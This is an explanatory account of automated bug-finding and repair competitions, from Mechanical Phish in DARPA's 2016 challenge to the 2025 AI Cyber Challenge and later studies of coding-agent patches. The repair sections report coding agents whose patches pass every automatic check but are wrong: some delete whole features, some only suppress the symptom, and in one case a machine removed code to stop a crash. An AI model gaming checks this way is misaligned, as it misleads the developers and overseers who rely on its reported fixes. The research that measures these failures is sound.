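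Changing a binary was risky. A tool that inserts instructions has to move others and then update every address that refers to them, but in a binary an address can look identical to an ordinary number. Mechanical Phish told them apart using rules of thumb, which could be wrong. Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2016) write in *(State of) The Art of War* that binary analysis is hard to scale partly because binaries lack high-level information about data structures. The machines of 2025 had source code, so they could edit that and leave the layout to a compiler.

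Mechanical Phish also made its patched programs hard to study. It added code that froze a popular emulator, a program that imitates a processor so that analysts can watch another program run. The organisers used the same emulator for their live display, which froze during the final.

The defences worked fairly well. Rivals broke into Mechanical Phish's services on 12 challenge sets, the fewest for any team, while the worst-protected machine was broken into on 18. Some of the 12 break-ins may have happened before a patch was in place. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) reports a better result for Xandra, which Davidson's team helped build. Xandra combined generic hardening with targeted patches, and a rival got past its defences in only one round on one challenge set.

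### Losses from strategy

Mechanical Phish ranked first of the seven machines for attack and second for security but only fifth for availability, according to Davidson. A few hours before the start, the team decided to patch every program as soon as possible, and that decision caused much of the damage to the machine's score.

The decision rested on a forecast. In the qualifying event, the machines had crashed about 70 per cent of the programs, and the team assumed that rivals would break into a similar share in the final. The actual figure was 24 per cent. Team Shellphish estimates that the rounds offline after each replacement alone cost about 17,000 points. The team later recalculated its score under other strategies:

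| Strategy | Points |
|---|---|
| Patch everything as soon as possible (actual result) | 254,452 |
| Attack as before but never patch | 267,065 |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 |

If Mechanical Phish had patched only after an attack, it would have beaten Mayhem by 1,464 points and won the $2 million first prize, assuming its rivals had behaved in the same way. That margin is smaller than the noise in the performance measurements. The evidence that patching lost the team points overall is stronger. Davidson estimated independently that Mechanical Phish's patches gained 13,162 points on the challenge sets that somebody broke into and lost 25,308 on the rest, a net loss of 12,146. The team's own figure is 12,613. By Davidson's estimate, only Mayhem and Xandra gained more from patching than they lost.

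Price and colleagues suggest that a machine should ideally have patched a service only after a rival broke into it. Team Shellphish considered this, but found it very difficult to tell from the available signals whether an attack had succeeded. Without that information, the best strategy depended on how many programs the rivals could break, which nobody could learn by analysing the programs.

### Losses from engineering faults

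Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits, partly because of bugs in its own code. A misplaced statement made one component skip every challenge set with more than one binary. Team Shellphish blames the rest of the gap on scheduling problems that it had not managed to identify. Recorded network traffic can contain useful starting inputs for a fuzzer, but another bug made the machine download all of it again every minute, and it soon fell so far behind that it analysed traffic from only the first 15 rounds.

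Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenge sets and had to withdraw 17 of them (22 per cent), 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they made it too slow. Fewer than 2 per cent had failed in tests on the earlier programs, so the team dropped thorough checking during the final, and the machine only checked that a patched program did not crash on a few fixed inputs. A timing bug also made it submit different patches for the same program in different rounds, which added to the downtime.

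In round 39 the machine patched one program, and the measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply. It then withdrew every patch. Team Shellphish attributes the fall to interference between services in the organisers' measurements. Price and colleagues describe a very similar case without naming the team, and attribute it to a service on the same computer that used too much processor time.

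More practice might have exposed many of these faults. DARPA let teams rehearse against its real game system, but the sessions usually came without notice and lasted only about 30 minutes, or five rounds. One session began while the team was moving its central database, so team members started the components by hand and kept the records on paper.

### Losses from the limits of analysis

Even with better engineering, some of the gap between crashes and exploits would have remained. A year after the team's first account, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote that the machine's list of methods was also too simple. A human attacker often uses other functions of a program to prepare its memory before triggering a bug. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with everything already in place. The team has not said how many of the missing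 exploits it attributes to this and how many to bugs in its code.

The machine also failed to find a crash that it judged exploitable in roughly half of the challenge sets, although all of them contained a flaw. Driller's blind spots probably explain some of these failures, and lack of time others. The circuit program took two and a quarter hours in the team's earlier experiment. The average challenge set in the final was in play for about 100 minutes, though the machine had much more computing power in the final.

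Shellphish had also qualified for the human contest at DEF CON, and it let Mechanical Phish play alongside its members. The machine recorded what people typed into a program while they looked for flaws, and used those inputs to start its own search. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, this often took it deep into programs, to flaws it could not have found without help. The machine found more than half of the joint team's vulnerabilities this way. Its human teammates gave it examples of inputs that reached the right places, but did not explain the programs to it.

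## The AI Cyber Challenge: finding flaws in real software

Mechanical Phish got deepest into programs when people showed it what sensible input looked like. Large language models, which are trained on text and code to write more of it, could supply such input without human help. DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, and with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the following year (Trail of Bits, 2025). Trail of Bits, which had failed to qualify in 2015, came second. Shellphish also returned, and third-placed Theori included former members of the Mayhem team.

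### The tasks

The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours, during which the teams could not access their machines. Each machine had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers sent out 53 tasks in batches. Five came without harnesses and earned no points, so Zhang and colleagues analyse the other 48. These drew on 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java.

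For each scored task, a machine received source code, build tools, and harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. According to the archive page for one AIxCC task, *Littoral Bonsai*, the program was systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, and each harness exercised only one small part of it, such as the code that reads a hosts file or JSON data.

Sixteen tasks were full scans, in which the flaws could be anywhere the harnesses reached, and the machine had 12 hours. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the machine also received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws the change had introduced or exposed. An old flaw counted if, for example, the change switched on a setting that made the flaw reachable. An input that already crashed the old version earned nothing.

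The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote new flaws, most of them modelled on historical ones, because language models might have seen the originals in training. The rules also banned the shortcut of comparing a task's code with a team's own copy of the same project.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". Real vulnerabilities also earned points if a machine could demonstrate such a crash.

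### Scoring

A proof of vulnerability was worth 2 points, a working patch 6, and a correct verdict on a static-analysis report 1. All three lost value steadily, down to half at the deadline. A machine could earn up to 7 more points by submitting a "bundle", which stated which proof, patch and report concerned the same flaw. A wrong link turned the bundle's points into a penalty. The score for a task was:

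```
score = A × (proofs + patches + verdicts + bundles)
A = 1 − (1 − r)^4
```

Here r is the share of the machine's submissions on that task that were accurate. Suppose a machine submits a proof and a working patch halfway to the deadline. Each earns three quarters of its full value, which is 1.5 points for the proof and 4.5 for the patch. Bundling the two correctly adds half their sum, for a total of 9 points. If the machine also made three wrong submissions on the same task, r is 3/6 and A is about 0.94, which reduces the total to 8.4 points.

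The machines worked separately and did not attack one another. A machine that did nothing would have done well in 2016 but would have scored no points here. A machine could also submit its own description of a flaw, in the guide's words "to demonstrate its understanding", but this earned no points.

### Atlantis and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how it runs many methods at once and lets them exchange inputs. For C programs it runs three general-purpose fuzzers in parallel, because each does better on different programs. Other components use concolic execution or steer a fuzzer towards a chosen piece of code. Language models read the harnesses and write scripts that generate input in the right format. They also look for suspicious code and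 try to trigger it directly, and even a failed attempt can give the fuzzers a useful starting point.

The team's incomplete logs from the final contain 118 inputs that passed verification. A component that handled both C and Java, and had the largest share of the team's model budget, produced 71 per cent of them. The components built specifically for C and for Java produced 15 and 13 per cent. Several inputs could trigger the same flaw, so these shares don't show how many flaws each component found.

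Theori's RoboDuck starts from suspected bugs. Some come from Infer, a static analyser that generally reports operations it cannot prove safe (Theori, 2025). About 99.9 per cent of these reports were false alarms. Others come from language models that read the code, either one function at a time or several files together.

RoboDuck then filters the reports in two stages. First, a language model labels each report as likely or unlikely to be real, and RoboDuck uses the probability of each label as a score. This costs about a tenth of a cent per report. The highest-scoring reports, at most 20 per cent of the total, then go to an agent (a language model that can use tools and choose its next step), which reads the relevant code and decides whether each report is valid, at a cost of about 50 cents per report. For 10,000 reports, the two stages together would cost up to about $1,010, compared with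 $5,000 for sending every report to the agent.

Another agent tries to trigger the remaining bugs. It uses a function that turns meaningful values, such as a username and password, into the bytes the harness expects. RoboDuck tests this function separately by checking in a debugger that each value arrives in the right variable. The agent then looks for values that trigger the suspected bug.

Fuzzing was RoboDuck's backup, though the fuzzers sometimes built on an agent's failed attempt and reached the crash before the agent did. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the code of all seven machines, found agents that wrote triggering inputs directly in five of them, although Theori believed that no other team had used language models this way. The other two machines, from the teams 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, produced their proofs by fuzzing and used language models only to support it. Trail of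 Bits estimated in *AIxCC finals* (2025), from interviews and before seeing its rivals' code, that the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain got about 90 per cent of its proofs from models.

### Results and conflicting counts

The table combines figures from Kim and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues. The count of proven flaws may include some real vulnerabilities as well as planted ones.

| Team | Points | Flaws proved | Spent on models | Total spent |
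|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | $600 | $7,800 |

Together, the seven machines found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86 per cent. The first published figure was 77 per cent, because Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave the total as 70. An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects this to 63, but Kim and colleagues still use 70. The corrected total also depends on how one counts, since five of the 63 are the same mistake repeated in one function of the program Shadowsocks.

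In the semifinal of August 2024, the machines found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities, or 37 per cent. The semifinal used only five projects and a much more restricted computing environment than the final. By the final, the teams had worked for another year and had newer language models. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, so the rise from 37 to 86 per cent doesn't measure how much the models improved.

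At the announcement, DARPA also reported 18 real vulnerabilities, 6 in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues list 25, with 10 in C and 15 in Java. They don't explain the difference, but Carney's slides described the information as incomplete until the teams and organisers had finished reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers. Most of the 15 in Java make a program run out of memory or stack space, which can stop a service but doesn't usually let an attacker take it over. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes a similar result from a practice round with the database SQLite. Theori's agents found many crashes that nobody had planted. At least two were security-critical, but most were not.

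DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 "per competition task". Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, meaning a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle, so one flaw could produce several successes. The figure is hard to reproduce. Running the machines cost $359,000 in total, including $82,000 for language models. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures imply about 430 correct submissions after removing duplicates, or roughly $830 each. To reach $152, DARPA must have counted many more successes or left out most of the computing costs. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 25 real vulnerabilities gives about $4,500 per distinct flaw. None of these figures includes the cost of developing the machines.

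### What fuzzing could do alone

The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winner while spending only $1,100 on language models. Later experiments by Zhang and colleagues help explain this. Several fuzzers running in parallel and sharing inputs, without language models, found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities.

| Planted vulnerabilities | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
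| Found only by the competing machines | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The first two rows add up to 56, but DARPA credits the machines with 54. This implies that plain fuzzing found two flaws that all seven machines missed.

The organisers deliberately made some of the planted flaws easy to find by fuzzing. They put several into Shadowsocks and systemd mainly to test whether machines could repair flaws and tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues also warn that 34 is approximate. It combines three runs of one setup, and longer runs or better starting inputs might have found more.

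Plain fuzzing did much worse in Java than in C. The planted C flaws were mostly memory errors, which an overlong or slightly damaged input can often trigger. Java checks memory accesses itself, so most of the Java flaws were of other kinds, such as path traversal, in which a crafted file name makes a program read or write outside its own folder. Triggering such a flaw may require a valid archive that contains a particular name in a particular encoding, and random changes rarely produce one.

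Some of the flaws the machines found could be triggered only by a particular kind of input, such as a PDF with an embedded form, a spreadsheet file, compressed data, or text that matched a complicated pattern. Language models could work out the format from the code and write a suitable input. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which relied most on language models, earned the most points for proofs in Java, with 31.6 and 29.7. Team Atlanta earned 27.0 and 42-b3yond-6ug earned 21.1. This comparison is a little unfair to Team Atlanta, because a fault made Atlantis fail on every task based on the Java library POI, where the organisers had planted seven flaws.

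Zhang and colleagues attribute the discovery of the 22 extra flaws mainly to language models. Most teams beat plain fuzzing on some tasks, but only a few had improved their fuzzers in ways that didn't involve models. Fuzzing Brain had little besides plain fuzzing and language models, and it still found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has rerun the final without the models.

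### Being told where to look

The machines found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing did not. Of these, 15 were in delta scans, although delta scans contained fewer than half of all the planted vulnerabilities (30 of 63). In one Wireshark task, the change was 354 lines long in a program of 4.9 million lines, so a machine could concentrate on about one line in 14,000, plus any other code those lines affected.

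Theori thought it too expensive to let agents explore an entire codebase for bugs, so in full scans its system, RoboDuck, gave a model pieces of code and asked for a single answer about each. In delta scans, RoboDuck could give the whole change to an agent, which looked up related code as needed and raised far fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues describe machines that read a change and directly wrote an input that triggered the flaw. In some cases the program reached the flawed code only through a function pointer, a variable holding the address of the function to call, so the route wasn't visible in any single line.

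Even so, 15 out of 22 doesn't show how much the hint helped. Nobody tested the same flaw both with and without it, and the flaws in delta scans may have differed in other ways. The delta scans with planted flaws also had small changes, of at most 1,407 lines. One delta scan without planted flaws had a change of more than a million lines, which is too large to narrow the search much.

The organisers supplied the hint. A machine checking a new change to a real project gets the same kind of help, because developers record every change. For code that has been in a program for years, nothing similar narrows the search to a few hundred lines.

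### The flaws that nobody found

Nine planted vulnerabilities were missed by all seven machines. Two of these, both in delta scans, were in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), on the blog daniel.haxx.se, curl's lead developer reviewed the flaws planted in his project. In one, the program copied text of any length into a 64-byte buffer. Three others were simple errors in handling made-up network protocols. He thought all the curl flaws were "rather straight forward" and that many current tools could find them.

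Those three errors must include the two that nobody proved, since Zhang and colleagues list exactly three planted flaws of this type in curl. The two were hard to reach because, for one or both, the input had to survive a series of bit operations, or had to be correctly encrypted and then encoded as text. Language models tend to make mistakes when they do such calculations themselves, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models need tools to check the results. A person can see the flaw at a glance without being able to write an input that triggers it, but under the contest's rules, a machine that couldn't produce such an input hadn't proved the flaw.

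Four more were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. One of its harnesses led to six planted flaws: four made the program run too long and two exhausted its memory. Two endless loops look much alike from outside, so the machines had trouble distinguishing new flaws from old ones. The easiest flaw also hid the others, because the program kept getting stuck there before the search could reach them. A machine could have patched that flaw in its own copy and continued searching, but none did.

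Individual machines also missed flaws because of how they ran their tests. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some machines ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof. An integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d showed up only with a particular sanitizer, which only Trail of Bits' machine used.

### Stability and the ranking

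Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the differences in score. Several of them built competing machines, including the winner, and others worked for the organisers, so they had unusually good access to the records but also a stake in how people interpret the results.

The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Atlantis scored in all of them, while Trail of Bits' machine stopped gaining much after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth. The most likely cause is a Wireshark task in the third phase that required about a terabyte of disk space for compiled files, but the surviving logs are too incomplete to confirm this. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, and the machine submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw.

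42-b3yond-6ug came second for proving flaws but sixth overall, because a bug in the code that submitted its patches lost it most of the points for repairs. Before penalties, Theori's RoboDuck had about 227 points and Trail of Bits' machine had 220. RoboDuck then lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions, which dropped it from second place to third and reduced Theori's prize from $3 million to $1.5 million.

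So the ranking is a poor guide to which method of analysis works best. Many flaws that plain fuzzing could find were in the later phases, where a simple machine that was still running could score after a more sophisticated one had stopped.

### Judging static-analysis reports

During the round, the organisers also sent out 13 reports like those a static analyser produces. Each gave a type of flaw and a location, but no input that would trigger the flaw. Eight of the reports were valid. Each machine had to classify the reports as valid or invalid and attach a written justification, but only the verdict affected its score.

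Atlantis and the machines from Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain relied mainly on proofs. They marked a report valid if an input they had already found crashed the program at the reported place, and generally gave no answer otherwise. This approach could confirm the eight valid reports but could not refute the other five, because that would require showing that no input triggers the reported flaw.

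Trail of Bits' machine gave one verdict and Fuzzing Brain's gave seven, and Zhang and colleagues report that all eight were right. Atlantis gave eight verdicts, two of them wrong. In both cases it had matched a real crash to an invalid report. The input exposed a flaw in the program, but not the one the report described.

The machines from Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug used a language model to judge each report, so they could answer "invalid" as well. They got 9 and 10 of the 13 reports right, respectively, while calling every report valid would have got 8 right. RoboDuck compared each report with its own list of suspected bugs, in effect treating the list as complete. It answered "invalid" if nothing matched and changed its answer if a match turned up later. About 62 per cent of its verdicts were correct.

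Thirteen reports are too few to rank these methods. If a machine labelled a report "valid" because of a crash, the organisers could check that crash against the report. They could grade an "invalid" verdict only because they already knew whether the report was valid.

### What the machines did not search

DARPA says the machines analysed more than 54 million lines of code. By Zhang and colleagues' count, which leaves out comments and blank lines, the 24 projects contain only about 9.6 million lines in their main languages. DARPA probably counted the same code repeatedly, since Wireshark alone appeared in seven tasks. Its figure also doesn't mean that a machine ran or examined every line.

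The harnesses also limited the search. HertzBeat, a monitoring system with 78,000 lines of Java, had only one harness. Flaws that caused no crash or other detectable failure didn't count, even if they made a program calculate the wrong dose or show one patient's records to another. Delta scans could also lead the systems to discard genuine flaws. Atlantis, for example, rejected any crashing input that also crashed the old version of the program.

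The five tasks without harnesses came closest to open-ended searching, because a machine first had to determine how to run the program and which parts to give input to. They included OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, and FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. DARPA treated these tasks as research and did not score them.

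## Repairs in the AI Cyber Challenge: when a local fix needs wider knowledge

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the machines' repairs were much harder to check than their proofs of vulnerability, which only had to cause one crash. A repair is correct only if no input can trigger the flaw and the program still does everything else it is meant to do. Checking the second condition requires knowing the program's purpose, which developers rarely write down in full.

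The closest thing most projects have to a description of intended behaviour is their test suite, but a finite set of tests checks only part of that behaviour. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, therefore call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests, and treat correctness as a separate claim. Even before language models, plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude for two repair tools, SPR and Prophet.

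Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP. Its range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on range(9.9, []) because it treated the second endpoint, an empty list, as text. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides whether the endpoints are text. A more defensive patch leaves that condition alone and raises an error just before the crash if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the tests PHP had at the time. But the defensive patch also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which is legal because PHP converts the '0' to a number. Only the test for this case, which the developers added with their repair, distinguishes the two patches.

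### The repair loop

Mechanical Phish had mostly hardened binaries without correcting any mistake in them. The machines of 2025 edited source code, and Zhang and colleagues found that all seven used much the same loop:

1. Diagnose the flaw. A language model reads the crash report and searches the code for the cause.
2. Write a patch.
3. Rebuild the program.
4. Rerun the triggering input and check that it no longer causes a failure.
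5. Run the project's own tests. (The machine from 42-b3yond-6ug skipped this step.)

If a patch fails, the machine gives the error to the model and tries again. A patch that deletes the whole feature containing the flaw can pass steps 3 and 4, and it also passes step 5 if no test uses that feature.

The winning system, Atlantis, had eight repair agents and submitted the first patch that passed its checks. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchIsland* that some of the agents were fast but tended to remove a function or make it return early. If all the agents had started together, these fast agents would usually have produced the first passing patch, so the team ran the agents that were more often right first.

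Most machines retested a patch on several triggering inputs before submitting it. Shellphish's machine also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes, and three machines used a language model to criticise some or all of their patches. The organisers could check more than any single machine. They ran each patch against every team's triggering inputs and reviewed patches by hand after the round.

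### Forty-three of 63

Together, the machines repaired 43 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. DARPA reports this as 68 per cent "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 is 68 per cent of all 63 and 80 per cent of the 54 that the machines found.

DARPA's figure of 25 per cent for the semifinal is also a share of all planted flaws, not just of those found. The machines found 22 of the 59 flaws, and no whole number of repairs out of 22 rounds to 25 per cent, whereas 15 out of 59 does. Fifteen repairs would be 68 per cent of the flaws found. Between the semifinal and the final, then, the share of all planted flaws that the machines repaired rose from 25 to 68 per cent, but the share of found flaws that they repaired rose only from 68 to 80 per cent. Most of the improvement in repair came from finding more flaws.

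The competing systems also patched some real vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches, all in Java, and Zhang and colleagues count 12. Atlantis's patch for a real flaw in PDFBox was identical to the one the project's maintainer adopted.

### Patches that passed every automatic check

When a machine didn't repair a flaw, it is often unclear from the competition records whether the repair was too hard or another part of the machine had failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two reference agents on all 63 planted vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions. One was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Atlantis that searches the code and writes a patch. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the competition's final.

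The agents didn't have to find the flaws. For each one, they received an input that triggered it, the sanitizer's report and the crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. Each agent had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches in each run. If the program rebuilt with the patch, no longer failed on the triggering input and passed the project's tests, two experts judged whether the patch was correct. The language model cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, and the expert review took a person-week for each agent.

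Claude Code produced repairs that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but the experts judged its repairs for 20 of those flaws wrong (38 per cent). MultiRetrieval's repairs passed for 57 flaws, and the experts judged them wrong for 26 (46 per cent).

The more accurate competitors did better. Of the patches that counted in the final, Atlantis got 31 of 37 right (84 per cent) and Trail of Bits' machine 19 of 24 (79 per cent). All 11 of Shellphish's patches were right, probably because its machine filtered them strictly. Theori's RoboDuck submitted more than 60 patches, of which 20 were right, and Fuzzing Brain's machine submitted 60, of which 14 were right. Zhang and colleagues trace most of these two machines' errors to bursts of submissions on one or two tasks. The accuracy figures for all seven machines imply that 99 of 202 patches were right.

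The competitors' error rates are not strictly comparable with those of the reference agents, because the competing systems mostly tried to repair flaws they had triggered, whereas the reference agents tried to repair all 63. Even so, the competing systems together repaired 16 flaws that neither reference agent could. The reference agents repaired nine that no competing system did, in one case because building Wireshark took up most of the 30 minutes that Atlantis allowed for a repair.

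That leaves 11 flaws that nobody repaired. Zhang and colleagues discuss seven of them, all in Java, and four are endless loops. A timeout report gives little indication of where the mistake is, and the machines' repair methods relied heavily on crash traces.

### How the wrong patches failed

In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, Team Atlanta (2026) repeated the experiment with newer agents and sorted 145 wrong patches by kind. Some fit more than one kind.

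The most common error, with 55 cases, was to change what the program does. One flaw planted in Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives, let a crafted symbolic link (a small file that points to another file) lead outside the destination folder. A correct patch only has to check where each link leads. One wrong patch also rewrote relative links, such as "../images/logo.png", as absolute ones. This blocks the attack, but the links stop working once someone moves the unpacked folder. In the image library libavif, another patch removed a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour of each pixel there depends on its neighbours.

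In 38 cases the patch suppressed the symptom and left the cause in place. For endless loops, a common wrong repair was to stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler example from mruby, a version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler produces simple instructions that a second component, the virtual machine, carries out. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler must pack them into an array. In some assignments two extra values count as arguments, so packing has to begin at 13. One line of the compiler used 14 by mistake. With exactly 13 arguments, the compiler left them unpacked, but the virtual machine counted 15, so it read an ordinary value as the address of an array and crashed.

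The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. A coding agent instead made the program check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was an array. That stopped the reported crash, but other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way without such a check, so similar calls still crashed. And if the first argument really was an array, the check passed, and the program treated that array as the whole list of arguments and calculated a wrong answer without crashing.

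Agents often patch near the crash. On an earlier benchmark of 300 flaws, Shen and colleagues found that 81 per cent of patches by OpenAI's coding agent Codex changed a function in the crash trace. For the 92 flaws that the developers had repaired outside the trace, 64 per cent of its patches still did so. Such flaws are also harder to fix. Another group's repair system, *Prism* (2026), fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, but only 13 of the 21 (62 per cent) whose proper repair lay outside the crash trace, compared with 90 per cent of the rest.

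Another 28 patches were incomplete. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in the networking library Mongoose, whose build merges many source files into one. The crash reports listed only the separate files, so the agents patched those and missed the merged one.

Fifteen patches used the wrong function or data type, often because the agent didn't know a convention of the project. For example, Wireshark has one function that returns the length stated in a network packet and others that return the length actually received. An attacker can send 60 bytes and state a length of 1,000. The planted flaw made the code use the stated length when copying data, and many agents added length checks that used the same stated length. Such a check looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know which lengths an attacker controls.

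### One mistake repeated five times

The organisers put the same buffer overflow in five places in one large Shadowsocks function that reads JSON data. Three machines repaired flaws for which they had no triggering input. Two of the three could write a patch only in response to a triggering input, so they must have repaired the extra flaws while working on one they had triggered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the machines recognised the pattern and fixed every instance together.

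An agent that had only guarded the failing line in Shadowsocks would have left the other four overflows in place. The five mistakes looked alike and were in the same function, so an agent that read the whole function could find them by comparison. Recognising the pattern didn't guarantee a clean repair, however. One reference agent's patch to that function contained an extra statement that made part of the program's encoding code unreachable. In mruby, by contrast, the agent had to connect a crash in the virtual machine with a wrong number in the compiler, and nothing in the crash trace pointed to the compiler.

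### Newer coding agents

Whether the error rate has fallen since 2025 depends on the flaws and on how researchers check the patches. The table shows how many patches looked successful but failed a closer check.

| Flaws | Agent or model | Closer check | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 from the AI Cyber Challenge | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Expert review | 38% |
| The same 63 | Best of ten agents, February 2026 | Expert review | about 20% |
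| 112 historical bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Developers' own test | 44% |
| The same 112 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers' own test | 33% |
| 213 hard to locate | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra inputs, outputs and tests | 39% |

The first two rows give the most direct comparison over time. Team Atlanta gave ten combinations of coding agent and model the same 63 flaws, with the triggering inputs. The best repaired about 45 correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment, even though the older agent had three runs and the new ones had one each. The share of wrong patches fell by about half. The weakest of the ten repaired about 36, and around 40 per cent of its plausible patches were wrong. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Without a specialised repair system, the best agent had about the same error rate as the more accurate machines in the 2025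 final.

Le and colleagues also found improvement, but it was slower than crash tests alone would suggest. The share of bugs for which the patch stopped the crash rose from 78 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 90 per cent with Opus 4.7. But a third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches still failed the test the developers wrote for their own repair. That figure may overstate the errors because, as Wu and colleagues point out, these tests can reject a valid patch for a harmless difference, such as the wording of a message.

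Shen and colleagues' 213 tasks are deliberately harder because every proper repair lies outside the crash trace. Models may also have seen published repairs for old flaws. On the earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. Shen and colleagues therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it. They then tested patches on additional crashing inputs and checked whether the patched program gave the same output as a correctly repaired copy on harmless inputs.

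The three best agents stopped more than 97 per cent of the original crashes but solved only 57 to 59 per cent of the tasks. Increasing Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task raised its score by only about two percentage points. The top three machines from the AI Cyber Challenge, running on newer models, solved between 30 and 48 per cent of the tasks. In a network traffic analyser, the machine from Trail of Bits stopped an overflow by deleting all the code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

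*AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports a worse result from the password-manager company 1Password. Of 6,080 patches by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 54 per cent left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. However, the patches concerned only six vulnerabilities, and 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* notes that the total includes prompts of mixed correctness. The 54 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

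The error rate has fallen on flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, but wrong patches remain common, especially when the cause is far from the crash. Models newer than those in these studies are now available and may do better.

Searching for a counterexample can catch some of the remaining errors. The system *P2Patch* (2026) treats each accepted patch as a new target and tries to trigger the same vulnerability in another way. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities, it succeeded in 41 per cent of runs, and each success gave the repair agent another input to block. A failed search doesn't prove the patch is complete or show whether the program still behaves as intended. Team Atlanta also had a model choose between several agents' patches for the same flaw. With three candidates, this usually matched or beat the best single agent.

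Shen and colleagues could detect changes in behaviour because they already had a correctly repaired program for comparison, which nobody has for a new flaw. Comparing the patched program with the flawed original is possible, but a correct repair sometimes has to change the output, as it did in mruby. Expert review is usually reliable, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), but too slow for the number of flaws now waiting for repair. Team Atlanta had to review 630 patches by hand to get its error rates.

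## Bug search at scale since the competitions, and how many flaws remain

A contest lasts only a few hours or days, so with more time the machines might have found flaws that they all missed. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which supplied the harnesses for the AI Cyber Challenge, has fuzzed open-source projects continuously since 2016. Since 2024, agents built on language models have searched much of the same software and found serious flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. Neither kind of search can show that a program has no flaws left, but statistical methods can give some indication of what a long search has probably missed.

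### Ten years of continuous fuzzing

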